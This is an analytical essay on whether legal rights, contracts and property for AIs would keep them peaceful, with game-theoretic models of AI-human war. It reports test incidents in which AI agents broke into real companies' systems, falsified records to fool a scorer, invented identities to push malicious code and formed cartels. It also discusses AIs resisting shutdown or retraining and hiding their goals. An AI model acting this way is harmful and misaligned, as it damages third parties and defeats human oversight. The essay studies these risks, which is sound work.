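Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to respect one another's property but not that of humans, and the message board is closer to this than to Hanson's single legal order. The resemblance is limited, because the "owner" of a file was only in charge of it and had no right to sell it or profit from it. The agents were also mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Barnett and Assadi have in mind AIs that compete for wealth, which these agents did not do.

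The findings by Wijk and colleagues do count against Barnett's suggestion that copies might each want more for themselves. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with a lot of working time left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to "sacrifice". It reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, so it may not have given up much. But agents also shared discoveries freely and didn't seem to free-ride on each other's work.

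Grace's argument relies on plotters fearing informers, but no agent in these transcripts alerted a human. A search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought it was not their job, or saw no way to reach anyone. But these agents had no reason to expect a reward for informing or a punishment for keeping quiet. Developers could test her argument more fairly by giving agents a channel for reports and training them to use it.

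Courts and auditors also need records they can trust. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they say the model may have been too charitable to the agents or even misled the investigators.

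### Other intrusions during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total. That rate, about 0.004 per cent, is a poor estimate of how often Claude would trespass, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even those in which it never came across a real company's systems.

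In each run, Claude's task was to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but Claude was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor. It is more informative to compare what Claude did once there were signs that a target was real.

- **Opus 4.7** took access credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real. It carried on each time, and in two runs it told itself that the company must be part of the exercise.
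- **Mythos 5** put malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. It then entered the systems of a security company. Early on it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it talked itself into believing that everything was staged, partly because the date was 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, worked out later that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

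Anthropic considers these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, though the false instructions do excuse much of the models' behavior. They excuse Opus 4.7 least, since it had recognized that they were false. Anthropic is encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Andon Labs' results are another reason for caution, because the improvement they showed in one model did not carry over to the next.

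The argument from self-interest depends on somebody detecting the crime. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. The tester discovered them by going through its own logs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

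In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It also left public messages offering help to other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

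AISI tested the agents under permissive conditions, with open internet access, the developers' safeguards turned off and no rule against deceiving people. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules, as in the Hugging Face case. Barnett argues that AIs will keep to laws that leave them a lawful way to get what they want. It fits that claim that agents in both tests broke the rules when they saw no permitted solution. But in some of AISI's runs the agent had everything it needed to succeed honestly and still broke the rules. A lawful route helps only if the agent prefers it, and these agents may have tried whatever looked promising. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

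### Designing agents to obey the law

If agents do not reliably keep to the law by default, developers could try to design them to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should comply strictly with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. The paper also argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. Agents could have these duties without having rights. For example, an agent could have a duty not to steal without being able to own anything.

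Ignorance of the law does not seem to be the main reason AI agents break it. In the July Arena test, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. TechRepublic reports that it later moved towards similar schemes anyway, proposing to divide up products or set minimum prices. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just presented it as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both accounts may be true, since a model that rarely deceives in ordinary use can still do so when its instructions reward only profit.

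Owners would also need more than an agent that refuses illegal orders. Nobody ordered an agent to break into Hugging Face, invent false identities or form a cartel. The agents had acceptable tasks and committed these offences partway through in order to finish them. A test that asks a model to commit a crime and records whether it refuses would miss this. Developers would have to check whether an agent keeps to the law through days of work on a hard task, with other agents urging it on.

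The large differences between models give some hope for this approach. On the same exercise, Mythos 5 went outside the rules far more often than Sol did, and GPT-5.5 did well in a market where Opus 4.7 lied. So temptation alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, and training probably explains much of the difference. But developers can't yet predict which models will follow the rules.

### Who answers for the agents?

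The agents cannot be sued, so any legal responsibility for the intrusions lies with people and organisations. Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, began helping them repair the damage, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. In *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert for organisations that use agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

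The agents lost nothing that would deter the next one. AISI ended every run of its exercise within an hour of the alarm, including runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. At OpenAI, many of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent shut down a few hours early loses little except the chance to finish. It has no savings that a court could take and no later career that a conviction could damage.

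## Would the right to own property and make contracts keep AIs peaceful?

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs something to lose, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have. They argue that AIs that could own property, make contracts and sue would lose more than they gained from a war with humans. To test the idea, they model relations between humans and AIs as a simple game, first under today's law and then with these rights.

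### Why each side attacks

The game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". Models of war between states use a similar simplification, treating each country as having one set of aims. Salib and Goldstein add that treating AIs as one player may be close to accurate, since copies of one system with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker.

Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company may copy, alter or delete it, and the police and courts will enforce that right. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, while a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company would gain by switching. It owns all the AI's time and earnings, so the AI can't use either to pursue its own goal. An AI that understands this will expect to be replaced and has a reason to resist. Governments would probably help the company, which gives the AI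 a reason to disable them too. The company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down but bears only part of the risk of retaliation, which everyone shares.

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. Both sides would try to make an attack permanent, because a partly defeated opponent might recover. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

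| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

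Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order rests on the assumptions that an attacker gains by winning, fighting destroys resources, striking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. If a lone attacker got only 2,500, for example, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep the peace. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That makes it a demanding test for a remedy, but it doesn't establish that war would happen without one.

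Threatening to punish AIs would not help in this game, because a court could not make things worse for an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

### What many small trades change

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it. If the AIs broke it and won, no court would remain to hear a lawsuit, and the humans who could have brought it might all be dead.

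Courts can enforce smaller bargains. An AI needs computing power, and people own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for time on them. Today the computers' owner could take the vaccine and withhold the computer time, and the AI's maker could confiscate whatever it earned.

Salib and Goldstein model one such sale. Without a contract, a party that cheats ends up with 5 and its victim with nothing, so neither risks a deal and each is left with 1. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, each side gets 2 if the deal is broken and 3 if it is honoured, so both do best by keeping their word.

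Each trade earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have earned by attacking.

This result is weaker than it looks because Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is true only if there is enough trade each year. Suppose both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year. A hundred trades a year bring in 300 a year, which is worth 6,000 today if the trade continues forever. Peace is still the better choice, though it takes more than 35 years of trade to become so instead of 17. Fifty trades a year are worth only 3,000, which is not enough however long the trade continues.

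The model also treats 5,000 as the attacker's total payoff, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits, so only future trades would give it a reason not to attack. An AI that expected 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000, would gain by attacking, even if it had traded honestly for centuries. Humans who could predict when this would happen would have a reason to strike first, and AIs would then have a reason to strike before the humans did. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end.

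Even with unlimited trade, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because neither side wants to keep the peace while the other attacks. The more trade each side expects, the more suspicion it can tolerate before attacking becomes the better choice. In the model, an AI that expects 1,700 more trades should attack if it thinks humans are more than 9 per cent likely to do so. With 2,000 trades, the threshold is 50 per cent, and with 5,000 it is 91 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, which would make peace very robust if each were worth as much as in the model. Nobody knows how the gain from a typical deal would compare with the gain from taking over the world.

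They think the law could reduce suspicion, because humans who grant rights while AIs are still weak give up the chance to exploit them, which makes the offer believable. They would grant the rights as soon as AIs could reliably use them to their own advantage. Children can usually cancel their contracts because they might agree to foolish ones, and AIs still agree to foolish ones too. For example, one customer talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

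Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade encourages peace. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither group was about to surpass the other at everything. And the Cherokees lost their land even though they traded with their neighbours.

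### Why not simply protect AIs from harm?

People who worry that AIs might suffer usually propose a different kind of right, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Salib and Goldstein test whether such rights would also protect humans. With these rights, an AI's owner could still make it work without pay but could not delete it.

In the paper's example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This keeps the peace, but only while humans exploit the AI. If humans stopped out of kindness, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking, instead of the 3,000 it would get by staying peaceful.

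A small change in the numbers also makes this peace impossible. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, so humans and an obedient AI have only 3,999 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division works.

Humans would also find it hard to promise this kind of protection credibly, because whatever AIs gain from it, humans lose. AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once it required them to give up too much. Humans who expected AIs to grow stronger might also prefer to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein claim that contract rights avoid both problems because trade benefits both sides. Trade does give humans a reason to keep their promise, but it doesn't remove the danger that they will attack before AIs grow stronger. In Fearon's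 theory, an expected shift in power can lead states to war even when both would gain from peace.

The authors nevertheless recommend their approach to people who care mainly about AI welfare. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what would make an AI conscious, but anyone can observe how it behaves. An AI that can refuse a bad deal may also protect its interests better than a law written by people who have to guess what they are.

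### Contracts need property and courts

The right to make contracts would do little for AIs by itself. An AI that had earned a month of computing power would gain nothing if its maker could take the computing power back the next day, so AIs would also need property rights. They would need the right to sue over damage, because someone who could lawfully destroy an AI could threaten it instead of offering it a deal. Finally, they would need fair court procedures.

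Salib and Goldstein illustrate the need for such protection by quoting the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. It confiscated its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Many of them were rich merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general.

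This is better evidence for Assadi than War Communism is, because robbing one group damaged trade well beyond that group. But it offers human owners only limited reassurance. The damage spread through the victims' unpaid debts, so the prospect of similar damage would do more to protect people who had borrowed from AIs than people who simply owned a field. The Inquisition also carried on despite the damage, because it kept the money while the losses fell on the whole country.

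### What would humans have left to sell?

The authors accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing that AIs want. Humans could sell land, energy and computers, but only until the AIs had bought them. Lasting peace would therefore depend on AIs continuing to want human labour.

At first, people may be better than AIs at some jobs, such as handling awkward objects. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to surpass people at every job eventually, and from then on their argument relies on comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty.

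An AI can copy itself, so it may have no shortage of time, but it could be short of chips. For example, an AI might want to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Even if it is better than people at repairing servers, using chips to guide repair robots would leave less chip time for finding primes. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so the AI might hire them for the repairs and pay them with something it can easily spare, such as a vaccine formula.

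Property and contract rights would not keep an AI peaceful if it were short of energy, because humans need energy too. The authors say the AI would then do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The conflict might ease if the AI became more capable, for instance if it learned to build fusion reactors and ran short of chips instead. Nobody yet knows which resource will be scarce, and the argument depends on it.

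Comparative advantage also leaves out what a worker's land and energy would be worth to the AI, so it explains why an AI might prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but not why it would prefer trading to robbing them. Suppose a repair takes chip time worth $50 and a person will do it for $20. The AI gains $30 by hiring her. But if the land and energy that keep her alive while she works would be worth $40 to the AI, it would do $10 better by taking them and making the repair itself, before counting any losses from a fight.

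### Could rights make a later war worse?

Property rights could make an AI more dangerous, because an AI with money can buy weapons, influence and better hardware. Salib and Goldstein answer this worry by sorting AIs by power. If humans can reliably control an AI, giving it rights adds little danger. If an AI can defeat humanity with almost no risk to itself, rights make no difference. Rights matter for AIs between these extremes, which could harm humans badly but would risk a great deal by trying.

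The authors argue that giving these AIs rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if an AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. They can call a delayed war the worst case only because, in their model, war is almost certain without rights. If developers could have kept the AI under control for another ten years, granting it rights might create a new danger.

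One proposal for reducing the risk is to attach duties to these rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human supervision, invest in weapons or buy political influence. They might have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. Fines would depend on how far an offence could help an AI escape control, even if the offence had harmed nobody yet. The proposal also would not give AIs general rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets.

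Lawmakers could forbid AIs to get better at some jobs that humans still do best. That would preserve a market for human labour, but it would leave everyone poorer than they could be, and any country that refused to adopt the ban would gain an advantage.

Humans could also deter AIs from war by making sure they would lose a lot in one. An off-switch that worked only some of the time might be enough, as might a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing these chips would hurt AIs far more than people. However, AIs would have a strong reason to disable these systems, and trying to do so might start the war that the systems were meant to prevent.

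### How Barnett's and Assadi's proposals differ

Barnett thinks people should consider granting AIs rights once the AIs demand or require them. He expected that the first misaligned agents, which people could shut down, would either try to escape or ask for more freedom.

Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs these rights before AIs ask for them, which seems wiser than waiting. Under today's law, an AI that asks for its own bank account reveals that it has its own goals, which gives its maker a reason to retrain it. An AI that can foresee this will keep quiet. Requests might then come mainly from AIs that don't foresee the retraining or are powerful enough not to fear it.

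Barnett also argues that giving AIs these rights would cost little if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned AIs could donate their income to the people they cared about. This makes the rights look like cheap insurance, but they would cost more if AIs were only partly aligned and kept much of what they earned.

Assadi's proposal does not need AIs to want human labour, so it could still work if they stopped wanting it and Salib and Goldstein's proposal failed. But Salib and Goldstein's model would not support it in that case, because people who own property but do not work have no long series of trades to offer. Assadi's proposal would then depend entirely on other AIs fearing for their own property.

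### Who would build an AI that keeps its wages?

On AXRP, Assadi recalled Filan asking Salib in an earlier episode why anyone would build AIs if they are very expensive to make and can demand wages for their work. Filan suspected that the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development.

Assadi's simplest answer is that companies would train AIs to hand over their wages. He thinks Anthropic could easily train a version of Claude to do this. Filan replied that Claude was not yet good at staying coherent over a couple of hours. He would expect this training to be harder with more capable AIs, though he would not make a firm prediction. An AI that planned far ahead might promise during training to hand over its wages, then keep them once it was free.

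But if a company can make an AI give away everything it earns, it can presumably also make one that leaves people alone, and humans would not need AI property rights for protection. Assadi agreed that the proposal would have much less point if such control were guaranteed forever, but he gave several reasons to adopt it anyway. Alignment may be hard, in which case rights would discourage companies from building AIs that they can't align. Even if the earliest AIs are easy to align, their successors may drift away from human values as people select and copy the most successful ones. Property rights would then have to protect humanity in place of alignment.

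He also suggested treating the proposal as a pause that begins only if alignment is hard, and so accepted much of Filan's criticism. A company that couldn't make its AIs willing to pay would stop building them, which many people who fear AI would welcome. But a company or country that refused to recognise the AIs' rights would not have to stop.

As a compromise, the law could give the maker a share of the AI's income, and Filan thought something like a 10 per cent tax made sense. If an AI cost $1 billion to train, a 10 per cent share would repay its maker only if the AI earned $10 billion during its life, while a 50 per cent share would require $2 billion. Competition could make even $2 billion difficult to earn. Hanson expects wages to stay near subsistence if AIs are easy to copy, and an AI that earned just enough to pay for its electricity would have nothing to share. Salib and Goldstein's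 limits on copying could keep wages higher, but fewer AIs would then be available to do the work.

Filan and Assadi also discussed whether people might build free AIs just to trade with them. A free AI could benefit society even if it kept everything it earned, as a brilliant immigrant benefits his new country. Filan pointed out that this benefit would be spread across everyone, while one company would pay for the training. Assadi compared the cost of training to a signing bonus. But he believed that training makes up about half of a model's lifetime cost, and he would be surprised if any employer had ever paid half of someone's total compensation as a signing bonus. He agreed that trade alone would not justify the investment.

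Filan also doubted Assadi's claim that AI rights would push companies to work on alignment, arguing that companies already have a reason to do so, since an enslaved AI might revolt. Assadi replied that each company bears only part of that risk. After Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislature debated whether slavery was too dangerous to continue. Somebody compared slavery to tiger farming, which might profit the farmer but endangers the neighbours. If AIs kept their wages, a company that aligned them badly would lose its own money.

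Assadi is right that this would give companies a more direct incentive. But the incentive would be to build AIs that repay their makers, which is a narrow kind of alignment. An AI could repay its maker and still release a pandemic if it expected to profit. And since companies would select for AIs that seemed willing to pay, they might end up with some that were only pretending.

### Would AIs soon own nearly everything?

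In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from every trade, but real bargains can divide the gains unequally. AIs could also trade among themselves, work without sleep and save nearly all their wages. If they started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year while human wealth grew by 5 per cent, they would own half of all wealth after about 34 years and nine-tenths after about 51.

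Salib and Goldstein reply that peace depends on whether AIs gain more from trade than from war, and that a rich AI may still gain more from trade. They also expect humans to become much richer. If AIs made most goods cheaper, the jobs that still needed people could make up a growing share of the economy, as services did when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. But they admit that nobody can predict how far this would go.

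Inequality could break the peace indirectly, though not in itself. AIs that owned nine-tenths of the world could afford better weapons, and humans could do them less damage in return. The limits on buying weapons and influence would matter most then, when AIs would also have the most money to get around them.

### How do you hold a copyable agent to a contract?

To enforce a contract, a court needs to know who made the promise and what it can take if that party breaks it. An AI could borrow $1 million, copy itself to a server abroad and send the money to the copy. The original then couldn't repay the loan. The lender could seize an empty account or have the original deleted, but the copy would still have the money and the same goals.

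Salib and Goldstein do not resolve how to count AI systems. Making every copy liable for the same debts would address this fraud, but it would be unfair to copies that had since acted independently, and the court would still have to find the copies. Lawmakers could instead require each AI to register, keep its assets in a named account and get permission before copying itself. Company law similarly gives a company a name and separate assets, and sometimes lets creditors pursue owners who removed those assets.

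Lenders could also ask for collateral, or buyers could pay only on delivery. AIs could then make simple exchanges without anyone having to trust them. But Salib and Goldstein note that simultaneous exchange severely limits which deals people can make. A three-year contract to maintain a data centre, for example, requires one side to perform first. If AIs could not credibly promise to do their part later, there would be much less trade, which would weaken the argument that trade would keep AIs peaceful.

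### The law in 2026

Any of these proposals would require changing the law. According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems have neither rights nor duties under current law, however capable they are, and belong to their makers like other software. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract without a person reviewing it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the software, not the software itself.

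Some US states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood. Idaho barred granting personhood to AI in a 2022 statute, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, along with animals, plants and bodies of water. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

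In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", mainly because it was concerned about who should pay for the damage they caused. The European Union has not created such a status.

Legislatures can repeal these bans, but until then the bans send AIs the opposite signal from the one Salib and Goldstein recommend. A company could partly get around them by letting an AI manage a subsidiary, which can own property and sue in its own name. The AI could run a business and sign contracts on the subsidiary's behalf. But the company would still own the subsidiary and could replace the AI and keep the money, so the AI would have no savings of its own to lose by breaking the law.

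## Can humans lose their wealth lawfully once they lose economic and military power?

Even if no AI ever steals, every contract is honoured and every judge is honest, the woman with the house, the field and the chip shares could keep valid title to all three and still end up with very little. The law that protects her property also lets governments tax it, companies dilute her shares by issuing new ones, and richer neighbours outbid her for whatever she needs to buy. A loss counts as lawful here if everyone follows the rules in force at the time, including the rules for changing the rules.

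### Losing property without a theft

Suppose a farmer grows potatoes on a field she owns. It would rent for $5,000 a year, and she pays a fifth of that, $1,000, in land tax. Then an AI company finds that it could cover the field with servers, and the rent it would fetch rises to $250,000. She now owes $50,000 a year in tax and will probably have to sell, though at a high price. But if the legislature raises the tax until it takes the whole rent, as followers of the economist Henry George have long advocated, she won't get that price, because nobody will pay for land whose entire rent goes to the state.

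AIs' fear of being next, on which Assadi relies, would do little to prevent such a tax, because AIs would pay the same rate as humans and an AI that fills its land with servers could afford it. A tax on the savings of owners who do no work would worry AIs that expect to become obsolete, but a legislature could start it low and raise it slowly.

Courts and legislatures can also change what ownership includes. Lawyers used to say that a landowner owned the air above his land up to the sky. Aircraft made this unworkable, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court said the doctrine had no place in the modern world. It still held that the government had taken some of a farmer's property by flying military planes just above his chicken farm. AIs will probably create valuable things that nobody has owned before, and somebody will have to decide who owns them. People could keep everything they have now and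 still own very little of what becomes valuable next. Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) suggests that ownership of minds or computing power could earn far more than today's kinds of capital.

A shareholder could also lose wealth if her company gives new shares to the AIs that manage it. Suppose she owns 10 of the company's 1,000 shares and the company is worth $1 million, so her stake is worth $10,000. If investors buy 1,000 new shares at full price, the company gains $1 million and her stake keeps its value, although her share of the votes halves. If the directors give those new shares to the AIs instead, her stake falls to $5,000. A court might stop an outright gift, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the AIs had earned the shares, because it would have to judge work that no human fully understands. Millidge points out that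 investors already have little control over managers, who know the business better and care more about it than someone with a small stake in each of many companies.

An owner might also agree to a ruinous deal. One reader of the essay observed that people accept bad bargains and can change their minds about what they want, so an AI that is good at dealing with them could get more out of them than we would expect from today's economy. The law could protect adults from such deals as it protects children, but an owner who needs permission to sell her field has a weaker property right.

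### Fifty times richer, with less than half the share

Humans' share of wealth can also shrink without any new tax, new shares or bad bargains. Suppose humans own 60 per cent of all capital, AIs own 40 per cent, and all of it earns 20 per cent a year. If humans spend or pay in tax 6 percentage points of that return, their wealth grows by 14 per cent a year. AIs spend nothing and reinvest the full return, so theirs grows by 20 per cent.

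| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 222 | 248 | 47% |
| 30 | 3,057 | 9,495 | 24% |
| 60 | about 156,000 | about 2,254,000 | 6% |

After 30 years humans are 51 times as rich as at the start, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 60 to 24 per cent. AIs overtake them during the eighth year. Humans have chosen investments as good as the AIs' and nobody has cheated them, but their wealth shrinks by 5 per cent a year relative to the AIs'.

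The fall depends on humans spending more as they get richer. If they held their spending and taxes at the first year's amount, 3.6 units, they would still own 51 per cent after 30 years and would never drop much below that. But few people would voluntarily give up a 51-fold rise in their standard of living to keep a larger share, and they can't choose how much of the 6 points goes in tax. The example also assumes that AIs are unusually thrifty. An AI that wants paperclips must eventually spend money on them, though a patient one might save for a very long time first.

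A tax on AIs could stop the fall altogether. If AIs paid humans 3.6 per cent of their wealth each year, or 18 per cent of their income, humans could go on spending 6 points and keep their 60 per cent indefinitely. Many people pay more than 18 per cent tax on their wages. The hard part would be getting a government to pass the tax and collect it from AIs that own much of the economy.

Millidge expects humans to do worse than in the table, because they won't earn the same return as AIs. He argues that nobody can keep up by buying a little of everything. An index fund holds established companies, but most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, which often need little outside money and so sell investors only small stakes. Even if original owners lost only 1 per cent of their share in each round of growth, they would have half their original share after 69 rounds. He thinks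 that established owners today keep less than half of new value. If they kept half in each round, they would have about 3 per cent of their original share after five rounds. This arithmetic assumes that nothing flows back to them, so a tax on the newcomers would slow or stop the decline.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* seems to predict the opposite. It argues that once AI can replace workers, money will buy results more easily than ever, and people who already have capital will keep a permanent advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Scott Alexander's reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, explains that the advantage would last because everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate. The two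 predictions mostly compare different groups, so a shareholder could stay permanently ahead of her human neighbours while all of them fell behind the AIs.

In the table, the human share falls only because AIs own capital. If the law barred AIs from owning anything, the other 40 per cent would belong to people, though perhaps to very few of them. Millidge would therefore prevent any population of AIs from copying itself, trading and supporting itself. This conflicts directly with the case for AI rights, which would let AIs save so that they have something to lose. The faster those savings compound, the smaller the human share becomes.

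### Success or defeat?

The 30-year outcome is a great success by Barnett's standard, which is a comfortable retirement funded by growth. Millidge wants to prevent the loss of human control, but he too thinks that people might enjoy great abundance as their share shrinks towards zero. He notes that a modestly rich person today, with modern medicine and a house in the country, probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

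Enough growth could make generosity very cheap. According to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on people abroad, they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 once their wealth had doubled 16 times, measured by what it buys for human needs. At 20 per cent growth a year, 16 doublings take about 61 years. The essay mentions that the economy might double within months, which would shorten the wait to a few years. At either speed, people who live on their wages today would need support well before then.

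Being 51 times richer also helps only with things whose prices rise less than 51-fold. In the example, total wealth grows 126-fold in 30 years. If land prices rose as much, someone whose wealth had grown 51-fold could buy only about 41 per cent as much land as before. She would be fine if she already owned the land she needed and could pay the tax on it. A tenant would struggle, and so would a couple whose three children each wanted a house.

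Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is very wealthy by the usual measures. AIs might bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop making goods for people who account for a tiny part of demand. Some things, such as the paper's examples of entertainment and drugs, could still be nearly free, even for people who could not afford heating.

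They consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. The essay on capital objects for another reason. It imagines a society in which everyone is comfortable but nobody can rise by talent or effort, because AIs do everything better. A person would matter only if she or her ancestors were rich or well connected before AI took over. That would disappoint ambitious people even if humans still owned 60 per cent of everything.

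Others think a peaceful loss of power need not be bad. A commenter on Millidge's essay compared humans to aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who often gained as individuals from reforms that weakened their class. He thought people could come to see AIs as deserving a share of the future, as children do. Someone replied by asking whether he was proposing to surrender in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" The replier argued that whoever wins power usually approves of the result, so the losers should ask whether the winners will care about them.

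Barnett's position seems reasonable for someone who cares only about her standard of living, but the human share of the economy still affects what she will pay for land and energy. It also affects politics, since owners of three-quarters of the economy can pay for a great deal of lobbying. AIs would not need the vote to lobby. Kulveit and colleagues cite work pointing out that American companies are already allowed to fund political activity, and an AI that managed a company could presumably do so on its behalf.

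### Why would a state protect people it does not need?

Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them, without any coup or attack. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. They argue that governments have served their citizens partly because of elections but also, and perhaps more, because they could not function without them:

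- **Taxes.** About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers. A government that lives on taxes from work gains by having educated, healthy and productive citizens. If AIs did most of the work, it could live on the profits of AI companies.
- **Force.** Police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to act against it. In the last resort people can revolt. AI-run surveillance and weapons would not share these loyalties, and might let a government stop a protest before it began.
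- **Administration.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. AIs could replace them, and might make the law too complicated for people to follow without an AI's help.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace human officials and soldiers with AI. AI officials could work around the clock, and a country that kept human soldiers might lose a war to one that did not.

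A government might then stop protecting property. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) lists courts that protect property, along with schools and roads, as investments that states make because productive people repay them in taxes. It compares the future to rentier states, countries that live on oil or minerals and whose governments can get rich without relying on their citizens. People in these countries often do badly, which economists call the resource curse.

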